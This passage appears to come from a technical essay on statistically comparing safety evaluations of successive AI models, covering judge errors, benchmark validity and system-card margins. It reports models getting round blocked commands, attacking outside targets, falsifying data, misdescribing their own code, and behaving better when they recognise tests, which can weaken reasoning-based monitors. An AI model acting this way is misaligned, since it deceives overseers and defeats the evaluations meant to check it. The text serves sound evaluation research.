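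Much of the problem seems to come from the 100 copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Performance on direct requests had a correlation of 0.785 with performance on contextual requests, but they correlated with copyright performance at only 0.451 and 0.603 respectively. Without the copyright items, the test comes much closer to measuring one thing, though it still doesn't do so exactly. A one-trait model of the remaining items had a log-loss of 0.293 and a two-trait model 0.278, which means they typically gave the actual results probabilities of 75% and 76%.

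This matters when the difference between models is small. On the full 400 items, a new model that failed 12 fewer copyright items and 8 more of the other items would score one point higher than its predecessor, even though it had become more willing to help with harmful requests. Reporting the copyright items separately would keep readers from mistaking the higher score for an improvement in safety. The audit used HELM's AI judges and a strict pass mark, so HarmBench's original scoring might give a somewhat different pattern.

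### Items that favour one developer's models

If a benchmark measures one trait, two models with the same amount of that trait should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. When they are not, the item shows differential item functioning. Testers look for this by matching models on estimated ability and checking whether one group still passes the item more often than the other.

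The HarmBench audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, grouped into three ability bands, to find items on which models of similar ability from the two companies performed differently. The researchers set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no such differences. When they matched models on the single overall score, one method flagged 13 of the 398 items and a second flagged 17. When they scored direct, contextual and copyright items separately and matched models within each type, the first method flagged one item and the second flagged two.

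To see why separate scoring could have this effect, suppose one developer's models are good at withholding copyrighted text and poor at refusing direct requests, and another's are the reverse. Two models with the same total score, one from each developer, would then differ throughout the copyright items, and many of those items would look biased. Comparing models with equal copyright scores would remove the pattern.

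The flags don't show which developer's models are safer, because the method removes overall differences before making any comparison. Closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and open ones 50.7%, yet comparing the two groups produced no flags. The fall from 13 flags to one also doesn't prove that the items work the same way for both developers. The researchers matched models using the same items they were testing, which can hide a real difference between developers. With only 32 models, the analysis could also have missed moderate differences.

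The method needs groups of models, so a company can't use it to compare only A and B. If the company has enough past releases, it could compare generations instead. If newer models pass certain items more often than older models of equal ability, one explanation worth checking is that the newer models' training data included those items or close copies.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

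Tests of the same construct should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less with tests of other constructs, which is called discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both by running 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They analysed 48 of these benchmarks after removing those that were saturated or sensitive to formatting.

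Scores on benchmarks of the same capability were generally correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks of the same kind often weren't. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks.

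Calling BBQ a test of social bias can be misleading, because its scores may also reflect how well a model reasons. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

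Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge also predicted their agreement better than whether they had the same label. This supports the suspicion about AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and it means agreement between two benchmarks with the same kind of judge is weaker evidence than it looks.

When two refusal benchmarks have low agreement, a company can't replace one with the other and assume that the ranking of its models will stay the same. Either test may still be good, because "refusal" might cover weapons in one and insults in the other, and a model can treat these differently for good reasons.

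Correlations from a few models are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between recognising harmless agent records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. More encouragingly, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test after adjustment for general knowledge and reasoning. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the correlation suggests that both tests measure something in common that is specific to harmful compliance.

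### Separating safety from capability

The worry that safety scores merely track capability is older. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each model a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 capability benchmarks that best captured how the models differed. They then calculated its correlation with each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer:

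| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attacks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 to −0.81 |

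Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present a more capable model as a safety advance, and asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capability. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact values are now mainly of historical interest. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the problem remains.

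Like reliability, a correlation with capability depends on the set of models tested. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models it was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to establish that the correlation had really changed.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If B gives less dangerous medical advice because it knows more medicine, its users are safer in that respect. But the company can't credit its safety training without other evidence, and the same gain in knowledge may make B more useful to someone building a weapon.

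Capability can also make a model look less safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score despite being one of the weakest on science questions. This may be partly because it failed at harmful tasks it was willing to do. A successor that was equally willing to do harm but better at using tools would get a worse score. It would be more dangerous in practice, but only because it was more capable. Reporting refusals separately from completed harm would distinguish willingness from capability.

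### The case for a single score

Deciding whether to release B, or which model to buy, requires weighing strengths against weaknesses. A composite score with published weights makes that weighing explicit. Without one, readers will probably form their own overall impression, with weights that nobody can check. The parts of a composite don't have to measure the same trait. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together.

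There is also some evidence of a general safety factor. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked an AI judge to flag any misaligned behaviour in models' responses to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated behavioural audits. The rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models. This agreement may reflect a broad tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that everyday faults such as made-up facts may have driven both rankings, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rarer and more serious failures.

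Averaging benchmark scores seems more justified for capability than for safety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which capability benchmarks had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. But improving a model's refusal score tends to worsen its over-refusal score, and any average of the two depends on a judgement about how many unhelpful answers are as bad as one harmful one.

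The better practice is to show the components first and then test how far the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose B refuses 99% of harmful requests and A 98%, but B helps with only 90% of harmless ones and A with 95%. If refusal has weight w, B's lead in percentage points is

w × 1 − (1 − w) × 5

B scores higher than A overall only when w, the weight on refusal, is above five-sixths. A reader who gives refusal 90% of the weight should prefer B, and one who gives it half should prefer A.

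When a score has more components, a tester can draw many sets of weights at random to see whether the ranking changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) did this 2,000 times for a three-part score of four AI judges. GPT-5.4-mini came first in essentially every draw, but second place depended on the weight of one component. This test doesn't account for sampling error, and it can't correct a poor choice of components.

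*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) illustrates two other problems with composites. Two of its four components had a correlation of 0.996 across 12 models, so one behaviour effectively received half the weight. The paper also rescaled each component so that the best of the 12 models got 100 and the worst got zero. With this method, adding one very bad model would raise the others' scores even if their behaviour stayed the same. The paper describes its composite as a summary for readers who want one number, and doesn't treat it as a calibrated measure.

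A company doesn't need to weight the components of a score when the new model is at least as good on every one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. To support a claim like this, a company should run a non-inferiority test on each component.

### From a benchmark difference to a difference in use

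Even a score that measures one thing may not predict what users will encounter. Yu and colleagues call safety scores a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because prompts stand in for an abstract idea of safety and numbers stand in for the responses. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 68% use isolated, single-turn exchanges. To learn whether a difference in benchmark scores carries over to actual use, evaluators have to compare it with what happened after release.

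Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's benchmark of challenging prompts with their own simulation of deployment for several GPT-5 releases. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The benchmark predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of 13 cases and the simulation in 12. Seven of 13 is about what coin tosses would produce, but with so few cases the 95% interval for the benchmark's accuracy runs from 29% to 77%. The evidence that the simulation predicts better is not quite conclusive either. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.06 if the benchmark also missed the one case the simulation missed, and 0.125 if it didn't.

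The simulation's predicted rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and release. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the simulation can compare models, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release. A forecast can have a high correlation just by predicting which kinds are more common.

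In real use, the rate of misbehaviour for the typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those deployments, so the model alone wasn't responsible for the variation. A company that compares B's first week with A's last could easily mistake such variation for a difference between the models.

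The GPT-5.6 card reports benchmark results and simulated forecasts that conflict. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the benchmark score on difficult prompts about sexual content rose from 94.4% to 94.8%, but the simulation predicted that violations in ordinary use would also rise, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The benchmark score fell most for gore, where the simulation found no significant change. Both methods could be correct, because a model can improve on difficult prompts and get worse on common ones. But OpenAI used a 10% false-alarm rate without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the predicted increase in sexual content violations could be due to chance.

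Outsiders can attempt similar forecasts with public conversations, though less accurately. Using WildChat, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models separately on each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour and found an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from real use. Their errors in predicting rates were about 37 times larger for kinds of misbehaviour involving agents and tools, which rarely appear in conversations from 2023 and 2024.

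All this evidence comes from one company's models, and mostly from chat. Other developers could add to it by recording, for every category and release, how the benchmark score changed and what change they later observed in use. After several releases, they would know which benchmarks had predicted the changes in use. That record is useful only if the measurements stay comparable. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation pipeline. It could have avoided this problem by running the old pipeline alongside the new one for one more release.

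## Keeping the test the same for both models

Changing a test can also spoil a direct comparison between two models. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 5% of runs of one test. Nearly three weeks later, it reported 7.3% for the same model on a slightly updated version. If the next model had scored 6% on the updated test, it would have improved on Sol's 7.3%, but a reader who compared it with the original 5% would have thought it was worse.

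### What has to stay the same

Eight conditions should be the same for both models. Where that is impossible, the company should measure how much the difference matters.

- Items: small changes in wording can have large effects. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises whose instructions didn't mention internet access, and the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With instructions that ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.
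- Judge and rubric (the judge's scoring instructions): Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations with one that counts partial help as harmful. A model could score worse on the new test without behaving any differently.
- System prompt: in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra's lead over Sol was 15.4 percentage points without instructions on when to ask for confirmation. With those instructions, which users get by default, the harmful outcome rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra, a lead of 5.0 points.
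- Reasoning settings: on its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic averages results with reasoning on and off for models that offer both. Claude Fable 5.1 always reasons, so its scores come from one setting only.
- Tools and test environment: Anthropic dropped two tasks from a test of simulated attackers because they broke when it improved the isolated environment.
- Number of attempts: in the same test, Anthropic now gives every model eight runs.
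- Safeguards: filters outside the model can block a request or pass it to a different model.
- Model version: OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models than the ones it launched.

Safeguards can leave it unclear which model answered a test question. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers ran Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the programming interface, the same questions produced refusals, which testers could count as failures or retry on Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get. Either aim is reasonable, but a comparison needs the same one for both models. A safety test should ideally report both measurements,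 because a better filter can hide the fact that the new model is less safe than the last.

Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses to 500 items from 16 hosted models and matched them to earlier responses. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An outside tester could measure how much a model's responses vary from run to run, then use this method to check whether it is still the model tested earlier. The company can record which version it ran.

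### Why the older model has to take the test again

OpenAI says in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from earlier cards with the new ones. Anthropic notes under several tables that results for older models differ from earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". If a reader takes the old model's score from its own card, the comparison becomes:

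observed difference = change in the model + change in the test + chance

Running the old model on the new test removes the part of the score difference that comes from changing the test. After Anthropic changed its test of simulated attackers, it reran four models, including Fable 5.1. The old and new models should be tested at about the same time, and the judge should receive their responses in a random order without the models' names.

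If the old model is no longer available, a third model that has taken both versions of the test can help show how the test changed. But the change may not affect all models equally. Sol's rate of attempts to get round the block rose from 5% to 7.3% on the updated test, while Astra made no attempts on either version. Subtracting 2.3 points from every result on the updated test would therefore give Astra an impossible rate of −2.3%.

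### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the true harm rate, then

observed harm rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose model A has a true harm rate of 1% and model B has 0.5%. The table shows what a company would observe with different judges, and how many prompts per model it would need for 80% power in a one-sided test on independent prompts:

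| Judge | A's observed rate | B's observed rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00% | 0.50% | 3,700 |
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 1.89% | 1.45% | 10,200 |
| Same, but people remove the false alarms | 0.90% | 0.45% | 4,100 |
| 90% sensitivity, false alarms 1% for A and 1.5% for B | 1.89% | 1.94% | B looks worse |

False alarms cause most of the error because safe responses are much more common than harmful ones. In 10,000 responses from A, this judge would flag 90 harmful responses and 99 safe ones. B gives half as many harmful responses as A, but the judge would flag less than a quarter fewer responses from B.

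The problem in the last row is more serious because adding prompts would not fix it. A judge's errors can easily differ between models that write in different styles. Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5 on harmful requests mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. It often refused the explicit request, then gave practical details intended to reduce harm. Anthropic grades strictly on purpose, and it says the test flagged many responses that actively discouraged drug use. The gap between the two models' scores therefore depends partly on how the judge grades this style of answer.

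Response length can also affect the comparison. HealthBench, a test of health advice, scores a response against a list of criteria, so a longer response has more chances to satisfy them. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, but after OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead, 57.0 to 56.5.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their standard solution, the Rogan-Gladen correction, reverses the equation above:

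estimated true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For A, this gives (1.89% − 1%) / 0.89, or 1%. The estimate will be negative if the observed rate falls below f by chance. For example, if the judge flagged two of 400 responses, the corrected harm rate would be −0.56%. A company should treat a negative estimate as a sign that the data are too weak to give one.

The company also has to measure s and f, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people check the judge on m₁ responses known to be harmful and m₀ known to be safe. If q is the observed rate on n prompts, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

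SE = √[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)

With 10,200 prompts, A's corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.15 points if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly. If it had estimated them from 1,000 safe responses and 100 harmful ones, the standard error would be 0.38 points. Nearly all the increase comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, most of this uncertainty cancels in the comparison. The corrected difference is the observed difference divided by s − f. Its standard error grows by the same factor, so the correction makes the difference larger but no easier to detect. If the company has to measure the error rates separately for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.54 points, which is more than the half-point difference it wants to detect.

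A better solution is for people to read every flagged response and remove the false alarms. In the example, this would reduce the number of prompts needed per model from 10,200 to 4,100, and people would have to read about 140 responses across both models.

The harmful responses the judge missed still have to be estimated. Only about one in 1,000 of A's unflagged responses would be harmful, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. Testing the judge on responses already known to be harmful (positive controls) is more informative. If the judge caught 90 of 100 such responses from one model, the 95% interval for its sensitivity with that model would run from 83% to 94%.

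Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs that a grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong. peralice then looked more closely and found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own code. Reviewers should therefore check a model's actions as well as its description of them.

### Judges that favour one model or change over time

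A monitor can catch a smaller share of misbehaviour when the model it grades changes. OpenAI had Sol and Astra continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Suppose the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's. The two models would then have seriously misbehaved about 81 times each. That would be a steep fall in the monitor's catch rate, but ruling it out requires knowing what share of each model's misbehaviour the monitor catches on this kind of task.

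Judges may also prefer models related to them. Anthropic asked its models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling them that Claude had written the transcript and sometimes that another company's model had. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the author was Claude, but only by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show this bias clearly.

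This bias would probably cancel in a comparison of two Claude models, but it could matter in a comparison with another company's model. The experiment tested the effect of a label, so a judge might still favour a familiar style without being told who wrote the response. Anthropic's automated audit for Mythos 5.1 used Claude Mythos 5, one of the models compared, as the judge. A second judge from another company would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

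Replacing a judge can make an unchanged model look safer. If a new judge has the same 90% sensitivity but halves the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%, A's observed harm rate falls from 1.89% to 1.40%. The old judge would have shown a slightly smaller improvement for B, whose true harm rate is half of A's. Companies have good reasons to upgrade their judges, and Anthropic did so for the cheating grader in its test of simulated attackers. When they upgrade, they should use the new judge on both models and have it regrade some saved responses to measure how much the scores changed because of the judge alone.

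### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness can distort a comparison even if every condition is identical, because the new model may be better at recognising the test. Let w be the share of trials in which a model recognises a test. The observed harm rate is

(1 − w) × harm rate when unaware + w × harm rate when aware

Suppose models A and B both respond harmfully 4% of the time when they don't recognise that they are being tested, and 1% of the time when they do. If A recognises 20% of the tests and B recognises 60%, their measured rates of harmful responses are 3.4% and 2.2%. B looks about a third safer, although both models would respond harmfully equally often to users who give no sign of testing them.

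Several measurements suggest that awareness is growing. When OpenAI simulated internal coding tasks, Sol's written reasoning showed signs of awareness in 2.8% of runs and Astra's in 9.6%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found awareness in 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples and 41.1% of Astra's at the same reasoning setting. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting, so changing the reasoning setting can also change awareness. The 43% that cheema cites for Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts is up from 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

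Awareness of being tested doesn't rise with every new model. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 mentioned the possibility of a test about as often as earlier models did. But developers may find awareness hard to prevent. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which awareness increased even though the researchers had removed examples showing it.

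Knowing that it's being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, recognised scenarios as traps, and still took covert actions. A model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Astra attacked outside targets in a UK AI Security Institute simulation, and the institute couldn't tell whether this was part of the reason. If so, the test would overstate how dangerous the model is in real use. A company therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every safety score is too high.

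One way to estimate the effect is to leave out the tasks on which either model expressed awareness. When OpenAI did this for Sol and Astra, Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour was 57% lower than Sol's, compared with 53% lower on all the tasks. The awareness that Astra expressed doesn't seem to explain its improvement. A rough calculation supports this. If awareness prevented all serious misbehaviour in the 9.6% of runs where Astra expressed it, and Astra would otherwise have misbehaved in those runs at Sol's rate, then without it Astra would have had about seven more flags. Its total would have been about 41, still well below Sol's 73.

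This check can't remove awareness that a model doesn't express. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity in a simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The activity suggested that the model treated the conversation as a graded exercise, although no test was mentioned in it. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, so when Astra doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that it is unaware of one.

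For some results, awareness is a much bigger concern than chance. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Chance can't explain that gap. But because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had only three days to test it, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

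Another approach is to change how much a prompt looks like a test. peralice added a line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 with it. If Fable 5.2 already treated the task as a test without the line, even the 23-point gap may overstate its improvement in real use.

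peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint about what the testers wanted. A broader study, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, covered about 32,000 runs from six models. Test-like wording predicted changes in refusal more reliably than mentions of testing in the models' reasoning did. But no single added clause had a clear effect after correction for multiple comparisons, and the post describes its evidence as correlational.

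Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress its representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Suppressing it increased misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect in another model. The method could miss part of the model's awareness or disturb something else, so a null result isn't conclusive.

For a release decision, the most practical test is to run both models on two versions of each item, one that looks like ordinary use and one that is openly labelled as a test. If B's lead is similar in both, test awareness is a less likely explanation for it. If the lead appears only when the test is obvious, the company shouldn't claim that B is safer in use. Response-pattern statistics can flag some deliberate changes of behaviour during a test. With a 10% false-positive rate, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 80 to 100% of runs in which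 a prompt made a model overly cautious on selected items, but only 35% of runs in which it made the model overly cautious throughout.

### Finding the largest source of error

Classical test theory puts all error into one term. Generalizability theory, which grew out of it, splits that term into variance from items, responses, judges and settings. If these sources act independently, the variance of B's lead over A is

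V_items/n_items + V_responses/(n_items × n_responses) + V_judges/n_judges + V_settings/n_settings

Each V measures how much B's lead varies from one item, response, judge or setting to another. n_responses is the total number of responses each model gives to each item across all settings. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that researchers already have tools for studying such variation but use them unevenly.

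In the running example, where B leads by one point on 400 prompts, suppose that V_items is 60 and V_responses is 90, in squared percentage points. Together they give a standard error of 0.61 points, the same as the paired standard error calculated earlier with the judge and settings treated as fixed.

To estimate V_settings, the company could run the prompts under four different system prompts. Suppose B leads by 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 points. The variance of these leads is 0.83. Randomness in the responses alone would produce a variance of about 90/400, or 0.23, which leaves 0.6 for the settings. To estimate V_judges, the company could have several judges score the same responses and measure how much B's lead varies between judges. Suppose this variance is 0.25.

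The company can now compare different ways of using a larger budget. The last four rows all require 1,600 responses from each model:

| Test | Standard error of B's lead |
|---|---|
| 400 prompts, one response each, one judge, one setting | 1.11 points |
| 400 prompts, four responses each | 1.03 points |
| 1,600 prompts, one response each | 0.97 points |
| 400 prompts, one response in each of four settings | 0.78 points |
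| Same, with two judges | 0.69 points |

With one judge and one setting, the standard error would be 0.92 points even with an unlimited number of prompts. Varying the system prompt is a much better use of the budget here than writing 1,200 new prompts. More prompts would have been better if V_settings had been close to zero.

Estimates from four settings are rough. For example, the 95% interval for the variance of 0.83 runs from about 0.27 to 11.6, assuming a normal distribution. The formula also leaves out interactions, such as a judge that is strict only on certain prompts. A fuller analysis would estimate these separately. The formula also misses any error shared by every setting and judge. If all four system prompts make the test equally obvious, B's lead could be stable across them and still come from evaluation awareness.

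A source of variation doesn't always belong in the calculation. If every user will get the same system prompt, the company can test only that prompt and drop V_settings, but its conclusion then covers only products that use that prompt. Developers who build on the model with their own system prompts need the wider standard error or a new test with those prompts.

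## Reading the safety comparisons in published system cards

Outside readers can't rerun a company's tests with other judges or system prompts. They have only the published scores, margins of error for some of them, and a few sentences from the company about what changed. That is often enough to work out whether a difference is larger than chance would likely produce, how big a change the test could have missed, and whether the company's description matches its numbers.

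### What the plus-or-minus sign means

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model's harmless response rate on harmful requests as 94.67% (± 0.73%), compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Claude Opus 5. The tables don't define "±", which could mean one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large.

A reader can find out what the ± margins mean by recalculating one from a test whose size Anthropic reports. The new model scored 99.67% (± 0.66%) on 300 harmful prompts about elections, so it failed once. One failure in 300 gives a standard error of 0.33 points and a 95% half-width of about 0.66. In the same table, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.67% (± 0.93%) of 300 harmless prompts, and two refusals in 300 give a 95% half-width of about 0.93. The margins in this table are therefore 95% half-widths, and those elsewhere probably are too.

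With only one failure, the normal approximation behind that margin is unreliable. The Wilson interval for the harm rate runs from 0.06% to 1.9%.

If the two results are independent, their margins combine like standard errors:

half-width of the difference = √(0.73² + 0.16²) = 0.75 points

Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.4 points for the decline. If the published margins were standard errors, the interval would be 0.2 to 3.1 points, which would still exclude zero.

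On requests about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 scored 95.69% (± 0.96%) and Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.88% (± 0.66%). Whether this is a clear decline depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, the interval for the decline is 1.0 to 3.4 points. If they are standard errors, the interval runs from a decline of 4.5 points to an improvement of 0.1, and the test shows no clear change.

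### Gains and losses in Fable 5.1

The table below treats every margin as a 95% half-width. The smallest change that a two-sided test would detect with 80% power is 1.43 times the half-width of the difference, where 1.43 is (1.96 + 0.842)/1.96.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Earlier model | Change in points, with 95% half-width | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | 94.67% | 96.34% (Opus 5) | −1.67 ± 0.75 | 1.1 |
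| Harmful requests, consumer app | 99.53% | 98.54% (Opus 5) | +0.99 ± 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Disordered eating, no system prompt | 95.69% | 97.88% (Mythos 5) | −2.19 ± 1.17 | 1.7 |
| Child safety, long conversations | 84% | 89% (Mythos 5) | −5 ± 7.8 | 11 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 60% | 54% (Mythos 5) | +6 ± 19.8 | 28 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first three changes. The last two are unresolved.

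The decline in the first row follows an earlier one, as Opus 5 had already scored 0.60 points (± 0.26) below Fable 5 on the same test. The harm rate therefore rose from 3.1% for Fable 5 to 3.7% for Opus 5 and 5.3% for Fable 5.1, an increase of about 70% over two releases. Anthropic describes the latest score as "somewhat below that of recent Claude models", which is accurate but understates the decline.

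The size of this decline is uncertain. Much of it depends on how strictly the judge treats advice on safer drug use, as explained earlier. Fable 5.1's margin is also oddly wide. If the prompts are independent, ± 0.73 corresponds to about 3,600 responses, whereas Mythos 5's margin on the same test corresponds to about 27,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. If Fable 5.1 answered fewer prompts, a different mix of topics or languages could account for part of the decline. Still, some of the decline is probably real. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts of longer conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent, or relaxed a refusal it had already given.

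On disordered eating, Anthropic writes that the model "performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5", but the share of responses scored as harmful rose from 2.1% to 4.3%. The p-value is about 0.0002, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons. The main doubt is whether the prompts are independent, because the test covers seven languages. If every prompt appears in all seven, the increase is statistically significant only if the correlation between versions of a prompt is below about 0.4. In the consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 99.43% and Fable 5 scored 99.64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

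Anthropic says that the child-safety results for long conversations are "within the margin of error". That is correct, but the test was too small to be reassuring. The margins of error suggest that each model was tested on roughly 150 conversations. The measured rate of inappropriate responses rose from 11% to 16%, an increase of almost half. If that increase is real, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would take around 750 conversations per model.

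The self-harm test is weaker still. Its margins of error are consistent with 50 conversations per model, and at that size it would miss a true decline of 14 points about seven times in ten. The conversations also may not be independent, because several may come from the same scenario. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, for example, generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If the self-harm test used ten conversations from each of five scenarios, a correlation of 0.1 within scenarios would increase the margin of error on the difference between models from 20 points to 27.

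Anthropic's tables include a check on this noise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of one model, and Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards that distinguish them. The two scored 58% and 54% on self-harm, and 88% and 93% on long conversations about elections. Scores can therefore differ by four or five points between two runs of the same model, and the changes in the last two rows of the table are hardly larger.

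### Scores without a margin of error

Some of the results on AI agents are reported without a margin of error. When Anthropic asked its models to carry out malicious coding tasks, the new model refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%, an improvement of 6.7 points. Each model received 61 prompts ten times. If all 610 responses were independent, the margin of error would be 3.8 points. If each model always responded to a given prompt in the same way, there would be only 61 independent results, and the margin would be 11.9 points. The correct margin lies between the two, unless pairing the models' results by prompt narrows it further. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the number of refusals for each prompt.

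On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, the new model refused 85.71% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. If each task counts as one result, the new model failed 16 tasks and Opus 5 failed seven. McNemar's exact test then gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.09, depending on how many failures the models share, so item-level results could change whether the difference is statistically significant. This calculation is approximate because Opus 5's score averages runs with reasoning on and off. Mythos 5 also scored exactly 85.71%, and Anthropic calls its rate and the new model's comparable. With 112 tasks and no information about shared failures, the 95% confidence interval around that zero difference extends 9.2 points either way.

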